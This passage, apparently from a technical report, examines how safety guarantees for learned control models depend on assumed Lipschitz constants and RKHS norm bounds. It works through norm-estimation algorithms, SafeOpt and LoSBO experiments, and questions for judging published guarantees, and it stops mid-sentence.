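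The 90% is a probability over plants. The proof assumes that the norm of f and the norms of the simulated functions are independent draws from the same distribution, so the true norm is unlikely to be among the largest few. The paper acknowledges that f is fixed in the usual setting, that nobody can sample from the process that produced it, and that the method is therefore essentially Bayesian. It argues that assuming a value of B also restricts which functions are possible, and that its own assumption at least lets the data adjust the bound.

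How much the data can adjust is easiest to see with exact measurements. Let R be the sum of the randomly placed humps and s_R its interpolant at the sample positions. The simulated function is then s + (R − s_R), and because the second part vanishes at every sample,

‖simulated function‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖R − s_R‖².

The second term allows for roughness between the samples. It depends on the sample positions, the kernel, the number of humps and the weight limit a, but not on the measured values. Adding samples reduces it whether or not the plant is smooth.

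For the hidden bump, all 21 residuals are zero, so only this second term remains. With the exponential kernel, 500 random humps and a = 1, steps 1 to 4 return a B of about 2.7, which is below the bump's norm of 4.47. With a = 2, they return about 5.4, which is a valid bound. The data are the same in both cases, so B depends largely on the engineer's choice of a.

In a test on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, the method underestimated the norm twice, a failure rate of 1% where 10% was allowed. Each function was a sum of at least 100 randomly placed humps, so the test is weak evidence of how the method would perform on a plant that is smooth except in one narrow region. The algorithm also improved the controller of a real rotary pendulum in 30 experiments, all of them safe.

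Like the 2023 method, this one uses local norms. It places cubes of several sizes around each sample and estimates a norm in each, so it can explore smooth regions without accounting for rough ones elsewhere, such as settings near the point where a controller becomes unstable. The assumption about equal distributions must hold in each cube.

### Extrapolating with a proven convergence rate

Wenzel and colleagues return to extrapolating the interpolant's norm, but take the form of the curve from a theorem. Let τ be the smoothness of the kernel's RKHS, which is α + d/2 for a Matérn kernel, and suppose that f is somewhat smoother than membership of that space requires. Then, for evenly spread samples with fill distance h,

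‖f − s‖ ≤ C h^((ϑ − 1)τ)

for some constant C and some ϑ between 1 and 2 that measures the extra smoothness. The converse also holds, so the rate at which the missing part shrinks reveals how smooth f is. An engineer using the method needs to assume that f has some extra smoothness but does not need to know how much.

The first algorithm estimates the norm itself:

1. Measure f exactly on a sequence of increasingly dense sets of evenly spread samples.
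2. For each set, compute h and the squared norm of the interpolant, ‖s‖² = yᵀK⁻¹y.
3. Fit the curve c − c′h^β to these squared norms by least squares, with c, c′ and β unknown.
4. Return √c, the value that the fitted curve approaches as h goes to zero.

The curve has this form because ‖s‖² = ‖f‖² − ‖f − s‖², and the theorem describes how the last term shrinks.

The second algorithm aims at an upper bound:

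1. Use nested sets, so that each contains all the samples of the one before, and reduce h by the same factor ρ < 1 each time.
2. Compute the norm of the difference between each interpolant and the next. Because the sets are nested, its square equals the increase in ‖s‖².
3. Fit the curve a h^b to these norms, as a straight line on logarithmic scales.
4. Add up the squared increases that the fitted curve predicts for all finer sets. They form a geometric series, so the estimate is B² = ‖s₀‖² + a²h₀^(2b)/(1 − ρ^(2b)), where s₀ and h₀ belong to the first set.

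In the earlier example of x², the squared norms for 5, 9 and 17 samples are 2.47493, 2.51849 and 2.52961. The first increase is 0.04356 and the second is 0.01112, smaller by a factor of 3.92. If each later increase shrinks by the same factor, the remaining ones add up to 0.01112/2.92 ≈ 0.0038. The limit is then 2.53342, and the estimated norm is its square root, 1.59167, compared with the true 1.59164. With only three sample sets, both algorithms fit their curves exactly and give this estimate.

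The second algorithm's result is not a proven upper bound, because its derivation starts with a curve that lies above all the increases, but the least-squares fit runs through them.

### Results on test functions and a reactor

Wenzel and colleagues tested both algorithms on one-input functions with up to 513 samples and two-input functions with up to 81² = 6,561 samples. They could calculate the true norm for 16 combinations of a one-input function and a kernel, some of which are in the table. Matérn 0 is the exponential kernel, and Matérn 1 and Matérn 2 are successively smoother.

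| Function | Kernel | First algorithm | Second algorithm | True norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \|x\| | Matérn 0 | 1.52753 | 1.52757 | 1.52752 |
| x² | Matérn 0 | 1.59172 | 1.59188 | 1.59164 |
| sin(2πx) | Matérn 0 | 4.49859 | 4.49873 | 4.49880 |
| (x² − 1)² | Matérn 1 | 2.79939 | 2.80002 | 2.79682 |
| sin(2πx) | Matérn 1 | 21.18989 | 21.28833 | 21.19207 |
| sin(2πx) | Matérn 2 | 64.73353 | 65.03068 | 64.68946 |

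The first algorithm's estimate was within about 0.1% of the true norm in all 16 cases, but it was slightly too low in three, including sin(2πx) for Matérn 0 and Matérn 1. The second algorithm's estimate was never more than about 0.5% too high. According to the paper, the second algorithm always gave an upper bound, but the table there contains one exception: for sin(2πx) and Matérn 0, the estimate of 4.49873 is just below the true 4.49880.

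Such small shortfalls hardly affect the simple error bound B P(x). They matter more in the sharper bound, which contains √(B² − ‖s‖²), because B and ‖s‖ are almost equal when samples are dense. For sin(2πx), the interpolant through 513 evenly spaced samples, including both ends, has a norm of about 4.4987. This exceeds the first algorithm's estimate of 4.49859, so the expression under the root is negative. An engineer who uses the sharper bound should add a margin to the estimate.

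The fitted exponents give a partial check on the extrapolation. Most were close to 1 for the first algorithm and 0.5 for the second, as the theory predicts for functions that satisfy no special conditions at the edge of the domain. Some were much higher, such as 2.13 and 1.06 for (x² − 1)² with Matérn 0, so the norm converged faster. In the worked example, samples at both ends of the interval similarly raise the first exponent to 1.97. An exponent near zero would be a warning that the norm is growing so slowly that its limit is hard to locate.

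The control example is the chemical reactor's MPC law, which appears in an earlier section and in the 2023 paper. The first algorithm estimated its norm as 45.96. Wenzel and colleagues tested this estimate by interpolating the law from 50 random samples, and the error never exceeded 45.96 P(x) on the 100 × 100 grid.

The 10,000 successful checks are weaker evidence than they may seem. Adding x to the samples would increase ‖s‖² by the squared ratio of the error to P(x). Each check therefore passes if the interpolant through the resulting 51 samples has a norm of at most 45.96. The law could have a much larger or even infinite norm and still pass every check.

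### Conditions for using the algorithms

The algorithms need exact measurements at states the engineer chooses. An MPC law or a simulator can supply these, but a real machine usually cannot. Even small noise makes the extrapolation unreliable. With the exponential kernel on [−1, 1], independent noise of standard deviation 0.01 adds on average about 0.02 to ‖s‖² at a sample spacing of 0.1, about 2 at 0.01 and about 200 at 0.001. Wenzel and colleagues leave noisy data to future work.

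The method is also limited to a few inputs because it requires dense grids. The grid used for two inputs has 81 points per axis, and the same spacing for six inputs would need about 280 billion points. The theorem covers kernels of finite smoothness, such as the Matérn family, but not the squared-exponential kernel, for which nobody has yet proved a matching converse. The function f must also have the extra smoothness. If f belongs to the RKHS but has no extra smoothness, the norm can converge more slowly than any power of h, and the fitted curve then has the wrong form.

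The theorem guarantees that some constant C exists, but does not give its size or how small h must be before the norms follow the curve. The paper therefore calls the method partly heuristic and compares it to using the central limit theorem with a finite sample.

Both algorithms can fail on the hidden bump. Suppose the engineer applies the first algorithm to the model error on nested grids with spacings of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, all of which miss the bump. Every residual is zero, so the estimate is zero. The second algorithm has nothing to fit, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

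An engineer might notice that something is wrong with an estimate of zero, but there is no such sign when the algorithms are applied to the plant itself, −x plus the bump. On the same three grids, the squared norms are 2.32910, 2.33224 and 2.33306. They level off with an exponent of 1.93, and both algorithms return 1.5275, which is the norm of −x to four decimal places. The plant's norm is 4.73. At x = 0.35, the sharper error bound based on the estimate of 1.5275 is 0.004, but the interpolant's actual error is about 1.

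The bump satisfies the smoothness assumption because, with one input, the exponential kernel's RKHS requires only smoothness of order 1, and a function with kinks has every order below 3/2. The theorem holds for this plant, but the norms follow the curve only once the grids are fine enough to resolve the bump. Even with 513 evenly spaced samples, a narrower triangular bump of height 1 fits into a single gap, and its norm is at least 22.6.

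## What happens when the constant is wrong

An error bound guarantees that the model error is at most ε only if L or B is a valid constant. If the engineer's constant is too small, the theorem is still true but does not apply to the plant, and the error may exceed ε. The engineer cannot detect this from the computation, because the formula returns a number for any L and a reachability tool accepts any ε. The samples may not contradict the constant either, as in the hidden-bump example.

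### A constant that is too small

The noise-free bounds L h and B P(x) are proportional to their constants, L and B. For the bump, assuming L = 10 instead of 20 gives a certified error of 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, and assuming B = 2.24 instead of 4.47 gives 2.24 × 0.2235 ≈ 0.5, but the true worst error is 1.

The sharper RKHS bound, P(x)√(B² − ‖s‖²), can shrink much faster than B. In the earlier example with 21 measurements of 1, lowering B by about 5%, from 1.5 to 1.42, lowers the bound midway between samples from 0.11 to 0.03. Training error makes a bound less sensitive to the constant, because the training error term, e_max, does not depend on it.

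A wrong ε can still lead to a true conclusion. Suppose the engineer in the bump example assumes L = 10, so that ε = 0.5, and treats the model error as a disturbance to g(x) = −x. They can then prove that a state starting at 0.5 never rises above 0.5, which is true because the plant settles at about 0.38. They can also prove that a state starting at 0.35 is at most 0.364 after 0.1 units of time, but the plant has reached 0.377 by then. With L = 1 and ε = 0.05, they can prove that a state starting at 0.5 falls below 0.1 within 2.2 units of time, but the plant never does.

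*Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which the error band failed but the computed safe set, the set of states from which some control input can keep the system out of danger, still contained no unsafe state. The band extended 4.26 posterior standard deviations from the prediction, but the true dynamics were 4.41 away at the worst grid point. The proof did not guarantee this safe result because it needs the band to hold everywhere, but an error at a single point may not affect which states are safe. Running a machine without incident is therefore weak evidence that the constant behind its safety proof is correct.

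### Unsafe runs in safe optimisation

In a 2024 paper on the controller-tuning algorithm SafeOpt, Fiedler and colleagues measured how often a wrong constant causes harm. A setting x is safe if the controller's performance f(x) is at least a threshold h. SafeOpt starts from a few settings known to be safe, fits a Gaussian process to noisy measurements, and computes a lower limit on f(x), m_λ(x) − βσ_λ(x). If this limit is well above h at a safe setting, SafeOpt uses a Lipschitz constant to infer that nearby settings are safe too. It then tries the most uncertain setting among those that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set. If f lies below the lower limit somewhere, SafeOpt can try an unsafe setting.

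The result matters for learned dynamics because the inequality |f − m_λ| ≤ βσ_λ is the same whatever f represents. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) uses a bound of this form in model predictive control and requires an upper bound B on the norm of the unknown model error. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that such a B is known for the difference between each component of the true dynamics and a prior model. In both cases, too small a B makes the band too narrow, as it does in SafeOpt. The failure rates do not carry over to these methods, because they depend on the test functions and on how the algorithm chooses its samples.

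Fiedler and colleagues first tested the band without any tuning. They generated 100 functions on [0, 1], each with norm 10 for a squared-exponential kernel. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 random inputs, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. The regression used the correct kernel and noise variance. The only wrong value was β, which they set to 2, a customary choice in SafeOpt implementations, although the theoretical value exceeds B = 10.

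The band failed to contain the function in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882 between functions. The largest possible standard deviation for that average is about 4,450, which would occur if the band failed on every data set for some functions and on none for the others. So whether β = 2 works depends mostly on the function and only a little on the noise, and repeated success on one plant is little evidence that it will work on another.

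They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on each of 100 functions with norm 10. They placed the threshold slightly below each function's average, so that part of the domain was unsafe, and gave the algorithm a valid Lipschitz constant. The table shows the results for different values of β and B, with a permitted failure rate of 1% wherever β came from the theory. Final performance is scaled from 0% at the safety threshold to 100% at the function's maximum. The last row is for a method described below.

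| Version | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, all functions | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Theoretical β, B = 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Theoretical β, B = 10 (true norm) | 30.40% | 0 | 0 | 82.45% |
| Theoretical β, B = 20 | 68.34% | 0 | 0 | 76.69% |
| Lipschitz constant and noise limit only | 0.018% | 0 | 0 | 90.90% |

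For the worst function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs were unsafe with β = 2, and 1,338 with B = 2.5. Fiedler and colleagues emphasise these figures because the guarantee is supposed to hold for every function with norm at most B. The average rates across functions are much lower. With B = 2.5 the average is below the permitted 1%, so an engineer who tested that value on many functions and looked only at the overall rate would conclude that B was large enough.

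Understating the norm by a factor of four did less damage than might be expected, partly because β also has a noise term. With a permitted failure rate of 1% and λ equal to the noise variance, this term is at least √(2 log 100) ≈ 3.0, so β falls from at least 13.0 to at least 5.5. The theoretical band is also wider than necessary for most functions. With the true norm, none of the million runs was unsafe, although the guarantee would have allowed 10,000.

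Fiedler and colleagues point out that raising β by trial and error until the violations stop defeats the purpose of SafeOpt, which is meant for machines on which even one unsafe trial is unacceptable. They accept that SafeOpt has worked well in many applications, but conclude that in practice it makes behaviour cautious without guaranteeing safety.

A wrong kernel can have the same effect as a wrong B. Another test used a Matérn kernel whose length scale was four times too long. The functions still belong to the kernel's RKHS, but their norms there can be much larger than the assumed bound of 10. The paper reports unsafe settings in 12.57% of all runs and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. Both rates are far above 1%, but they contradict each other, because the worst function's rate cannot be lower than the average.

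### A constant that is too large

Overstating the constant keeps the guarantee valid but widens the bound, sometimes so much that the algorithm cannot certify any action. With B = 20, twice the true norm, SafeOpt made no unsafe trials, but more than two thirds of the runs never started. Even with the exact norm, 30% of the runs never started.

Tokmak and colleagues show both errors on a single function with norm 5. With B = 1, SafeOpt tried unsafe settings. With B = 25, it stayed safe but explored so little that it did not find the maximum in the trials available. They repeated the comparison on simulated robots. They trained a controller by reinforcement learning, then changed the simulation, for example by adding wind to a lunar lander, and let SafeOpt adjust the controller by adding a constant to its output. With a small B, SafeOpt often violated the safety constraints, sometimes by crashing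 the lander. With a large B, it mostly explored little or stopped early. On the two robots with the most inputs, six and eight, it made no noticeable progress even with a small B, because its grid of candidate settings was too coarse.

A small error in a Lipschitz constant can be just as serious. In Yang and colleagues' linear system, raising the assumed constant by about 5% stopped almost all exploration.

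Even an accurate constant can make the bound too loose in some places if the plant is steep only in others. Oh and colleagues compared their Gaussian-process band with the data-driven Hamiltonian, an earlier method that uses a single Lipschitz constant, L. At a new state, the earlier method assumes that each recorded input would produce the recorded rate of change, to within L times the distance from the recorded state. They computed L from the true dynamics, which an engineer could not do. The data-driven Hamiltonian recovered 51.3% of the true safe set in a system with 100 samples and L = 2.42, and 11.4% in a second system with 50 samples and L = 6.63. The Gaussian-process band recovered between 68.3% and 78.8% in the first system, depending on the permitted failure probability, and between 57.0% and 92.4% in the second, depending on the kernel.

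Part of this difference is unrelated to the constant. The Lipschitz method is limited to control inputs that appear in the data, whereas the Gaussian-process method can use any input. The guarantees also differ, because the Gaussian-process version treats the plant as a random draw. But the second system does show how a single constant can be too conservative. For a fixed input, the system's dynamics are linear in the state, with a slope that depends on the input, and the Lipschitz method applies the steepest slope to every input.

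If lost performance were the only drawback of a large constant, an engineer who cared mainly about safety could choose an enormous one. That choice is at least meaningful for a Lipschitz constant, because the engineer can compare a slope of 100 with the stiffness of the parts and judge whether anything in the machine is that steep.

Engineers usually have no reference value against which to judge a bound B on an RKHS norm. Suppose the model error is zero at the 21 samples on [−1, 1], and an engineer chooses B = 100 because it seems large for a function with values around 1. For the exponential kernel with ℓ = 1, the error bound midway between samples is 100 × 0.2235 ≈ 22, which is useless. For the squared-exponential kernel with the same length scale, the bound is at most 100 × 0.0035 = 0.35. This excludes every smooth bump of height 1 between two samples, because such a bump has a norm of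 at least about 280. B = 100 is therefore far too large for the first kernel and possibly too small for the second, although the graph of the function looks much the same in both cases.

### Safety from a Lipschitz constant and a noise limit

Fiedler and colleagues' alternative to SafeOpt, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation (LoSBO), decides what is safe from a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the size of the noise, without a norm bound. After measuring y at a setting x₁, it adds a setting x to the safe set if

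y − E − L‖x − x₁‖ ≥ h.

The noise limit gives f(x₁) ≥ y − E, and the Lipschitz constant gives f(x) ≥ f(x₁) − L‖x − x₁‖, so f(x) ≥ h. This bound is Milanese and Novara's lower envelope, applied to one measurement at a time. The guarantee is deterministic, and by induction it covers every setting the algorithm tries, provided the initial settings are safe.

For example, suppose h = 0, y = 0.5, E = 0.1 and L = 2. Then every setting within 0.4/2 = 0.2 of x₁ is safe. If the true constant is 4, performance could fall from 0.4 to −0.4 over that distance, and settings more than 0.1 from x₁ may be unsafe.

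Because the Gaussian process is used only to choose among safe settings, an engineer can adjust its kernel and β freely, even during a run. This is why β = 2 is harmless in the last row of the table but dangerous in the first. LoSBO made no unsafe trials, almost every run started, and its final performance was the highest of the five. It also outperformed SafeOpt run with the correct norm, both on functions from a Matérn kernel's RKHS and when the length scale was wrong.

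Fiedler and colleagues set the noise bound E to 0.02 in their main comparison, although the noise never exceeded 0.01. With E = 0.01, the method could choose a setting whose true performance is exactly at the threshold h. Noise could then push a measurement below h and trigger an emergency stop even though nothing is wrong. Doubling E keeps the true performance at least 0.01 above h, so no measurement falls below it.

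SafeOpt is proven, under certain conditions, to find the best setting it can safely reach. That proof does not extend to LoSBO, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly on some functions, although they found none in their experiments. LoSBO's hard limit on noise also excludes Gaussian noise, which has no maximum size.

The zero in the table follows from the theorem, because the experimenters knew each function and set the Lipschitz constant 10% above the steepest slope they found on a fine grid. It doesn't show that Lipschitz constants are easier to get right than RKHS norms, since SafeOpt also had no unsafe runs when it was given the true norm. Tokmak and colleagues object that the Lipschitz constant and the noise limit are both unknown in practice, and that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating an RKHS norm.

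The objection is right about estimation from data. Fiedler and colleagues make the related point that an algorithm cannot estimate L by sampling if the samples already have to be safe. But the original SafeOpt needs both a Lipschitz constant and a norm bound, so LoSBO drops the norm bound without adding a new constant for the function. (Tokmak and colleagues' variant avoids a separate L by deriving a limit on the function's variation from the norm bound B and the kernel.) Engineers can also sometimes justify a value for L. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest physical knowledge or detailed simulations as sources.

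The argument for replacing B with L is stronger for a dynamics model, whose slopes are often physical quantities such as stiffness or damping, than for controller tuning, the problem LoSBO was designed for. In controller tuning, f is the performance of a whole run, and its slope may be hard to guess. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system whose state is multiplied by a at every step. It settles down for a = 0.9999 and diverges for a = 1.0001. After 1,000 steps from a starting value of 1, the state is a¹⁰⁰⁰, whose slope with respect to a is 1,000 at a = 1 and about 20 million at a = 1.01. In the dynamics of the same system, where a is fixed, the slope of the next state with respect to the current one is only a.

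### Overconfident bounds in control

Experiments with learned dynamics show the same kind of failure. Capone and colleagues tested ordinary Gaussian-process bands on the Sarcos data set, which comes from a robot arm and has 21 inputs. They chose the length scales by maximum likelihood and used a band of √2 posterior standard deviations. If the model were correct, about 16% of the true values would lie outside the band. Instead, 98% of the test points fell outside with 850 or 5,000 training points, and 97% with 10,000. Their own band, based on the shortest plausible length scales, reduced this to 8%, 2% and 1% for the three training set sizes, respectively.

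The contrast may overstate the effect of the length scales. The test, as the paper defines it, compares noisy measurements with a band for the noise-free function. As data accumulate, the band can become narrower than the noise, and measurements then fall outside it even if the length scales are right. The theory also requires a larger factor than the √2 that Capone and colleagues use. They chose the smaller factor because the theoretical values are very conservative, but it leaves both bands in the test without a guarantee.

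An overconfident error band can also cause a controller to miss its promised accuracy. In one experiment, a controller learns the dynamics of a simulated one-link, motor-driven robot arm from 10 data points. It has to bring the arm to a target and eventually keep the tracking error below 1. It sets its gains, which determine how strongly it corrects an error, in proportion to the estimated model error, so a band that is too narrow makes the gains too low. In 100 simulations from random starting states, the controllers based on the ordinary band and on a fully Bayesian alternative missed the promised accuracy, while the one based on the wider band achieved it.

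Some experiments cannot reveal a constant that is too small. In Teutsch and colleagues' control test, described earlier, the assumed B = 1 is below the true norm of at least 1.38. Success is the share of 1,000 test states at which the controller can find an input that passes its safety check. A narrower error band can only raise this share, whether or not the band is valid. At x = −1, for example, the controller finds such an input only if the error bound is at most 0.6 plus the predicted value of the unknown term. With no data nearby, the prediction is about zero and the bound is about B, so the state counts as a failure with B = 1 but a success with B = 0.5.

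The comparison between bounds remains fair because all of them used the same B. To test whether that B is safe, the experimenters would have to apply the chosen inputs to the true plant and count how often the next state violates the limit. In a simulation they know the plant, so this check takes almost no effort.

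## Judging a guarantee stated for a learned model

A safety theorem for a system learned from data guarantees its conclusion only if its premises about the plant are true. Abstracts often state the conclusion without the premises, which a reviewer can recover by asking the six questions below in order. Five papers from 2025 and 2026 show how much the answers vary.

*Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) computes a safe set, a set of states that the controlled system never leaves. In *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposes a robot's next movements, and the method uses recorded data to compute where they could take the robot. If the computed region touches an obstacle, the method adjusts the plan or falls back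 on an earlier safe one. *Online Data-Driven Reachability Analysis using Zonotopic Recursive Least Squares* (Naderi, Hegazy and Alanwar, 2025) computes reachable sets from the latest measurements while the system runs. The other two papers were mentioned earlier in this report: the 2026 Koopman paper by Naderi and colleagues, whose model is linear in transformed coordinates, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, in which a robot learns a task by trial and error.

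| Paper | Premise | Conclusion if all premises hold |
|---|---|---|
| Strong and colleagues | A "known (but not necessarily tight) Lipschitz constant" | The state never leaves the computed set |
| Hafez and colleagues | "Sufficient offline data" to bound the constant | The robot does not hit a static obstacle |
| Naderi and colleagues, online | "Sufficiently dense data" | The sets contain every state the plant can reach in the next few steps |
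| Naderi and colleagues, Koopman | Error sets that "respectively bound" each source of error | The same, over a chosen number of steps |
| *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* | A "known bound B > 0 on the RKHS norm" | With high probability, the expected cost stays within its limit in every episode |

### On which domain does the bound hold?

Lipschitz constants and fill distances are valid only for a stated domain. Strong and colleagues connect the sampled states into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and their theorem covers the region these fill. In the reinforcement-learning paper, the norm bound has to hold for all states and actions. The paper assumes Gaussian noise, which has no maximum size, so no bounded region is certain to contain the state.

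In both papers by Naderi and colleagues, the domain is the set of all states and inputs that the plant can reach within the prediction horizon. The method is supposed to find this set, so nobody knows beforehand whether the samples cover it. An engineer can avoid this circularity by first choosing a larger box, justifying the constant and the fill distance on that box, and then checking that the computed sets stay inside it.

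The plant also has to stay the same between data collection and use. In one experiment, Naderi and colleagues put a 2 kg payload on a small racing robot. An older method based on earlier recordings no longer enclosed the robot's reachable states, while the online method adapted. Hafez and colleagues assume that their limits hold "consistently across offline collection and online execution", an assumption that a change as ordinary as an added payload can violate.

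### Does the constant belong to the plant, the model or their difference?

Strong and colleagues don't fit a model of the dynamics, so the plant's own constant is the right one to use. The reinforcement-learning paper bounds the norm of the difference between the plant and a prior model. That difference is also the right function to bound, and a better prior model can justify a smaller value of the bound B.

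The three reachability papers fit a model but use the plant's constant. The two 2025 papers also use the Koopman paper's margin for unsampled states, which an earlier section showed to be too small. A valid constant for the plant is therefore not enough to make their reachable sets valid.

Some theorems need a Lipschitz constant for the whole left-hand side of a safety condition such as W(f(x)) − W(x) ≤ 0. If W has a Lipschitz constant of 2 and f has one of 3, the left-hand side has a Lipschitz constant of 2 × 3 + 2 = 8. A reviewer who sees only "the Lipschitz constant is 3" should check which function it describes.

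### Did the authors derive, assume or estimate the constant?

A reader can check a derived constant by following the derivation. Whoever applies the theorem must supply evidence for an assumed constant, and an estimate from samples may be too small. The theorem of Strong and colleagues assumes a known constant, and they cite methods that estimate it from data, including those of Strongin, Wood and Zhang, and Huang and colleagues, as "making this a reasonable assumption". In July 2026, Liu and colleagues wrote that sampling-based estimates are "generally not guaranteed to be valid upper bounds". The theorem needs an upper bound, so having methods to estimate the constant doesn't justify the assumption.

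A version of the hidden-bump example shows how the gap can matter. Strong and colleagues describe the safe set by a barrier function W, which is at most zero inside the set and positive outside. At the corners of each triangle, which are samples, they require

W(next state) − γ W(present state) + b L c < 0,

where γ is a non-negative number, b limits the slope of W, and c is at least the distance between any two corners. The first two terms ensure that a sampled state in the set stays there after one step. The term bLc extends this to the states between samples.

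Suppose the next state is 0.5x at each of the 21 samples on [−1, 1], but the plant adds a bump of height 1 between 0.3 and 0.4. Let W(x) = |x| − 0.8, so the proposed safe set is [−0.8, 0.8], with γ = 0, b = 1 and c = 0.1. The largest slope between samples is 0.5, and using it as L adds 0.05. The left-hand side is at most −0.3 + 0.05 = −0.25, so the test passes. But the plant moves the state from 0.35 to 1.175, outside both the safe set and the sampled domain. The true value of L is 20.5, which raises the added term to 2.05, and the test correctly fails.

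In this example, the test passes for every L below 3. Authors could usefully report such a break-even constant, because a reader can then ask whether anything in the machine is that steep. It is also easy to calculate for the "violation-free" guarantees that Samari and colleagues describe in their July 2026 survey. Unlike the scenario approach, these allow no failures anywhere on the domain. The engineer evaluates the safety condition at samples with fill distance ϱ and finds its worst value μ, where negative means safe. The condition holds everywhere if

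μ + Lϱ ≤ 0.

With μ = −0.3 and ϱ = 0.05, the break-even constant is 6. The survey argues that a constant exists, but that argument does not give its value. If L is an underestimate, violations can occur even under a guarantee described as violation-free.

The Koopman paper's theorem assumes that each error set is large enough, including the one that covers unsampled states. Naderi and colleagues calculate that set from a Lipschitz constant and a fill distance estimated from the data. Their simulations cannot confirm the result, because the "exact" reachable sets they compare against come from random simulations, which can miss rare extreme states.

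The reinforcement-learning paper assumes a value for B. It suggests that the prior model could come from earlier data or a simulator, with B covering the remaining mismatch, but gives no method for finding B. Choosing a large B to be safe greatly increases the number of models required. The algorithm draws M random models from a Gaussian process and accepts only policies that are safe in all of them, and the proof requires at least one of the models to be close to the plant. With four state variables and a 5% chance that no model is close enough, the paper's formula gives a minimum M of 8,900 for B = 2 and 2.4 × 10¹⁴ for B = 4.

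The paper reports that far fewer models were enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover a smaller number. In its hardware test, a remote-controlled race car improved its driving and stayed safe in all three runs. That test used an ensemble of neural networks instead of the Gaussian process in the theorem, so the car had no proven guarantee, though the result is encouraging evidence for the general approach.

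### Did they compute the fill distance or assume it?

Strong and colleagues compute the distances they need from the corners of each triangle. Hafez and colleagues assume enough data to "lower-bound" the fill distance, but a proof needs an upper bound. If the assumed distance is too small, the margin doesn't cover the widest gaps in the data.

In the online paper, Naderi and colleagues estimate the fill distance as the largest distance from any sample to its nearest neighbour. They state that this is a good approximation if the data are evenly spread, but successive measurements of a moving machine usually are not. For samples at 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 on the domain [0, 1], the estimate is 0.01 and the true fill distance is 0.96.

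The estimate can be too small even for a perfect grid. If the spacing is s, each sample is s from its nearest neighbour, but in five dimensions the centre of a grid cell is s√5/2 ≈ 1.12s from the nearest sample. The racing robot's state and commands together have five dimensions: two for position, one for heading and two for the velocity commands.

The online paper states that its guarantees are "not theoretically ensured" while data are sparse but become valid as data accumulate. However, in both nonlinear examples, a simulated chemical reactor and the racing robot, the method keeps only the latest five samples for these estimates, so the data never become dense. The method predicts only three or four steps ahead, so the relevant domain is small and the sets may well be large enough, but the theorem does not show that five samples suffice.

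### What does the probability refer to?

Samari and colleagues distinguish randomness in the system, such as process noise, from randomness in the samples used to build a proof. A Bayesian guarantee adds a third kind by treating the plant as a random draw from a population. A 95% guarantee means something different in each case. None of the three covers the chance that an assumed constant is wrong, unless the method models it explicitly.

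The theorem in the reinforcement-learning paper holds for a fixed plant and a valid B, with probability at least 1 − 2δ over the noise in the training data and the random models. "Safe" means only that the expected cost of an episode is at most d. If a collision has cost 1 and d = 0.1, a policy that crashes in 5% of episodes counts as safe. The paper lists safety at every state as future work.

A deterministic guarantee is not necessarily stronger than a statistical one. Naderi and colleagues write that methods based on conformal prediction, which give coverage at a chosen confidence level, are not formal methods because their guarantees are statistical. The paper's own theorem is deterministic, but it may not apply to the plant if its constant is estimated, and nobody has calculated the probability that it doesn't. A statistical method at least comes with a failure rate and the conditions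 under which that rate holds.

### What keeps the system inside the domain?

An error bound holds only on its domain, so the safety proof has to show that the plant's state cannot leave that domain. Strong and colleagues do this by making the barrier function W positive everywhere outside the sampled region, so that leaving the region counts as leaving the safe set. If their premises hold, the theorem guarantees that the state stays inside the domain. Liu and colleagues instead assume that every trajectory stays where the Lipschitz constant is valid. That assumption is reasonable in a study of how many samples reachability analysis needs, but an engineer who uses the result would have to prove it.

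Hafez and colleagues use braking as a fallback. They assume that the robot can stop within a fixed number of steps and then stay still, that its dynamics are the same at every position, that obstacles do not move, and that the robot detects all of them. An engineer can test most of these assumptions directly. The method needs no assumption about the language model, because it checks the proposed inputs regardless of their source. But it uses the same reachable sets to check that the robot has room to brake, so an underestimated constant can also make the fallback unsafe.

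The reinforcement-learning paper assumes a safe starting point, meaning at least one policy that keeps the expected cost below the limit, with some margin, for every plant that the prior model and B allow. If B is large, there may be no such policy.

### When the engineer knows the plant's equations

Some learned models replace equations that the engineer already has, for example because a network is easier to analyse. Computation can then certify the model error without any assumption about unsampled behaviour. Mathiesen and colleagues do this as follows:

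1. Divide the domain into boxes. In each box, replace f by its linear approximation at the centre, and calculate from the equations how far f can deviate from it.
2. Use a neural-network verifier to search the whole box for a point where the network's error could exceed ε, given that deviation.
3. If no such point exists, the bound holds throughout the box.
4. If the verifier finds one, evaluate f there. The error may really exceed ε, which disproves the bound. Otherwise the linear approximation was too crude, and the method splits the box and tries again.

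For a 1 m pendulum, the term 9.81 sin θ has a second derivative of at most 9.81 in magnitude. In a box that extends 0.1 radians either side of its centre, the term deviates from its linear approximation by at most 9.81 × 0.1²/2 ≈ 0.049. Halving the box reduces this to about 0.012. Like the second-derivative bound in an earlier section, this calculation uses a limit on curvature, but here the limit comes from the equation. The certificate doesn't depend on a fill distance, because the verifier covers every point in the box.

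Mathiesen and colleagues applied the method to systems with up to seven dimensions. It requires only guaranteed linear limits on f in each box, not exact equations, and these limits can include bounded disturbances. An engineer who knows that a pendulum is between 0.9 and 1.1 m long could therefore certify one error bound for the whole range. The error bound holds only if the equations or limits describe the real machine and the state stays in the domain.

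### Rewriting a claim as a conditional one

The Koopman paper says that its framework provides "provable safety guarantees directly from measured data". A version that includes the premises would be:

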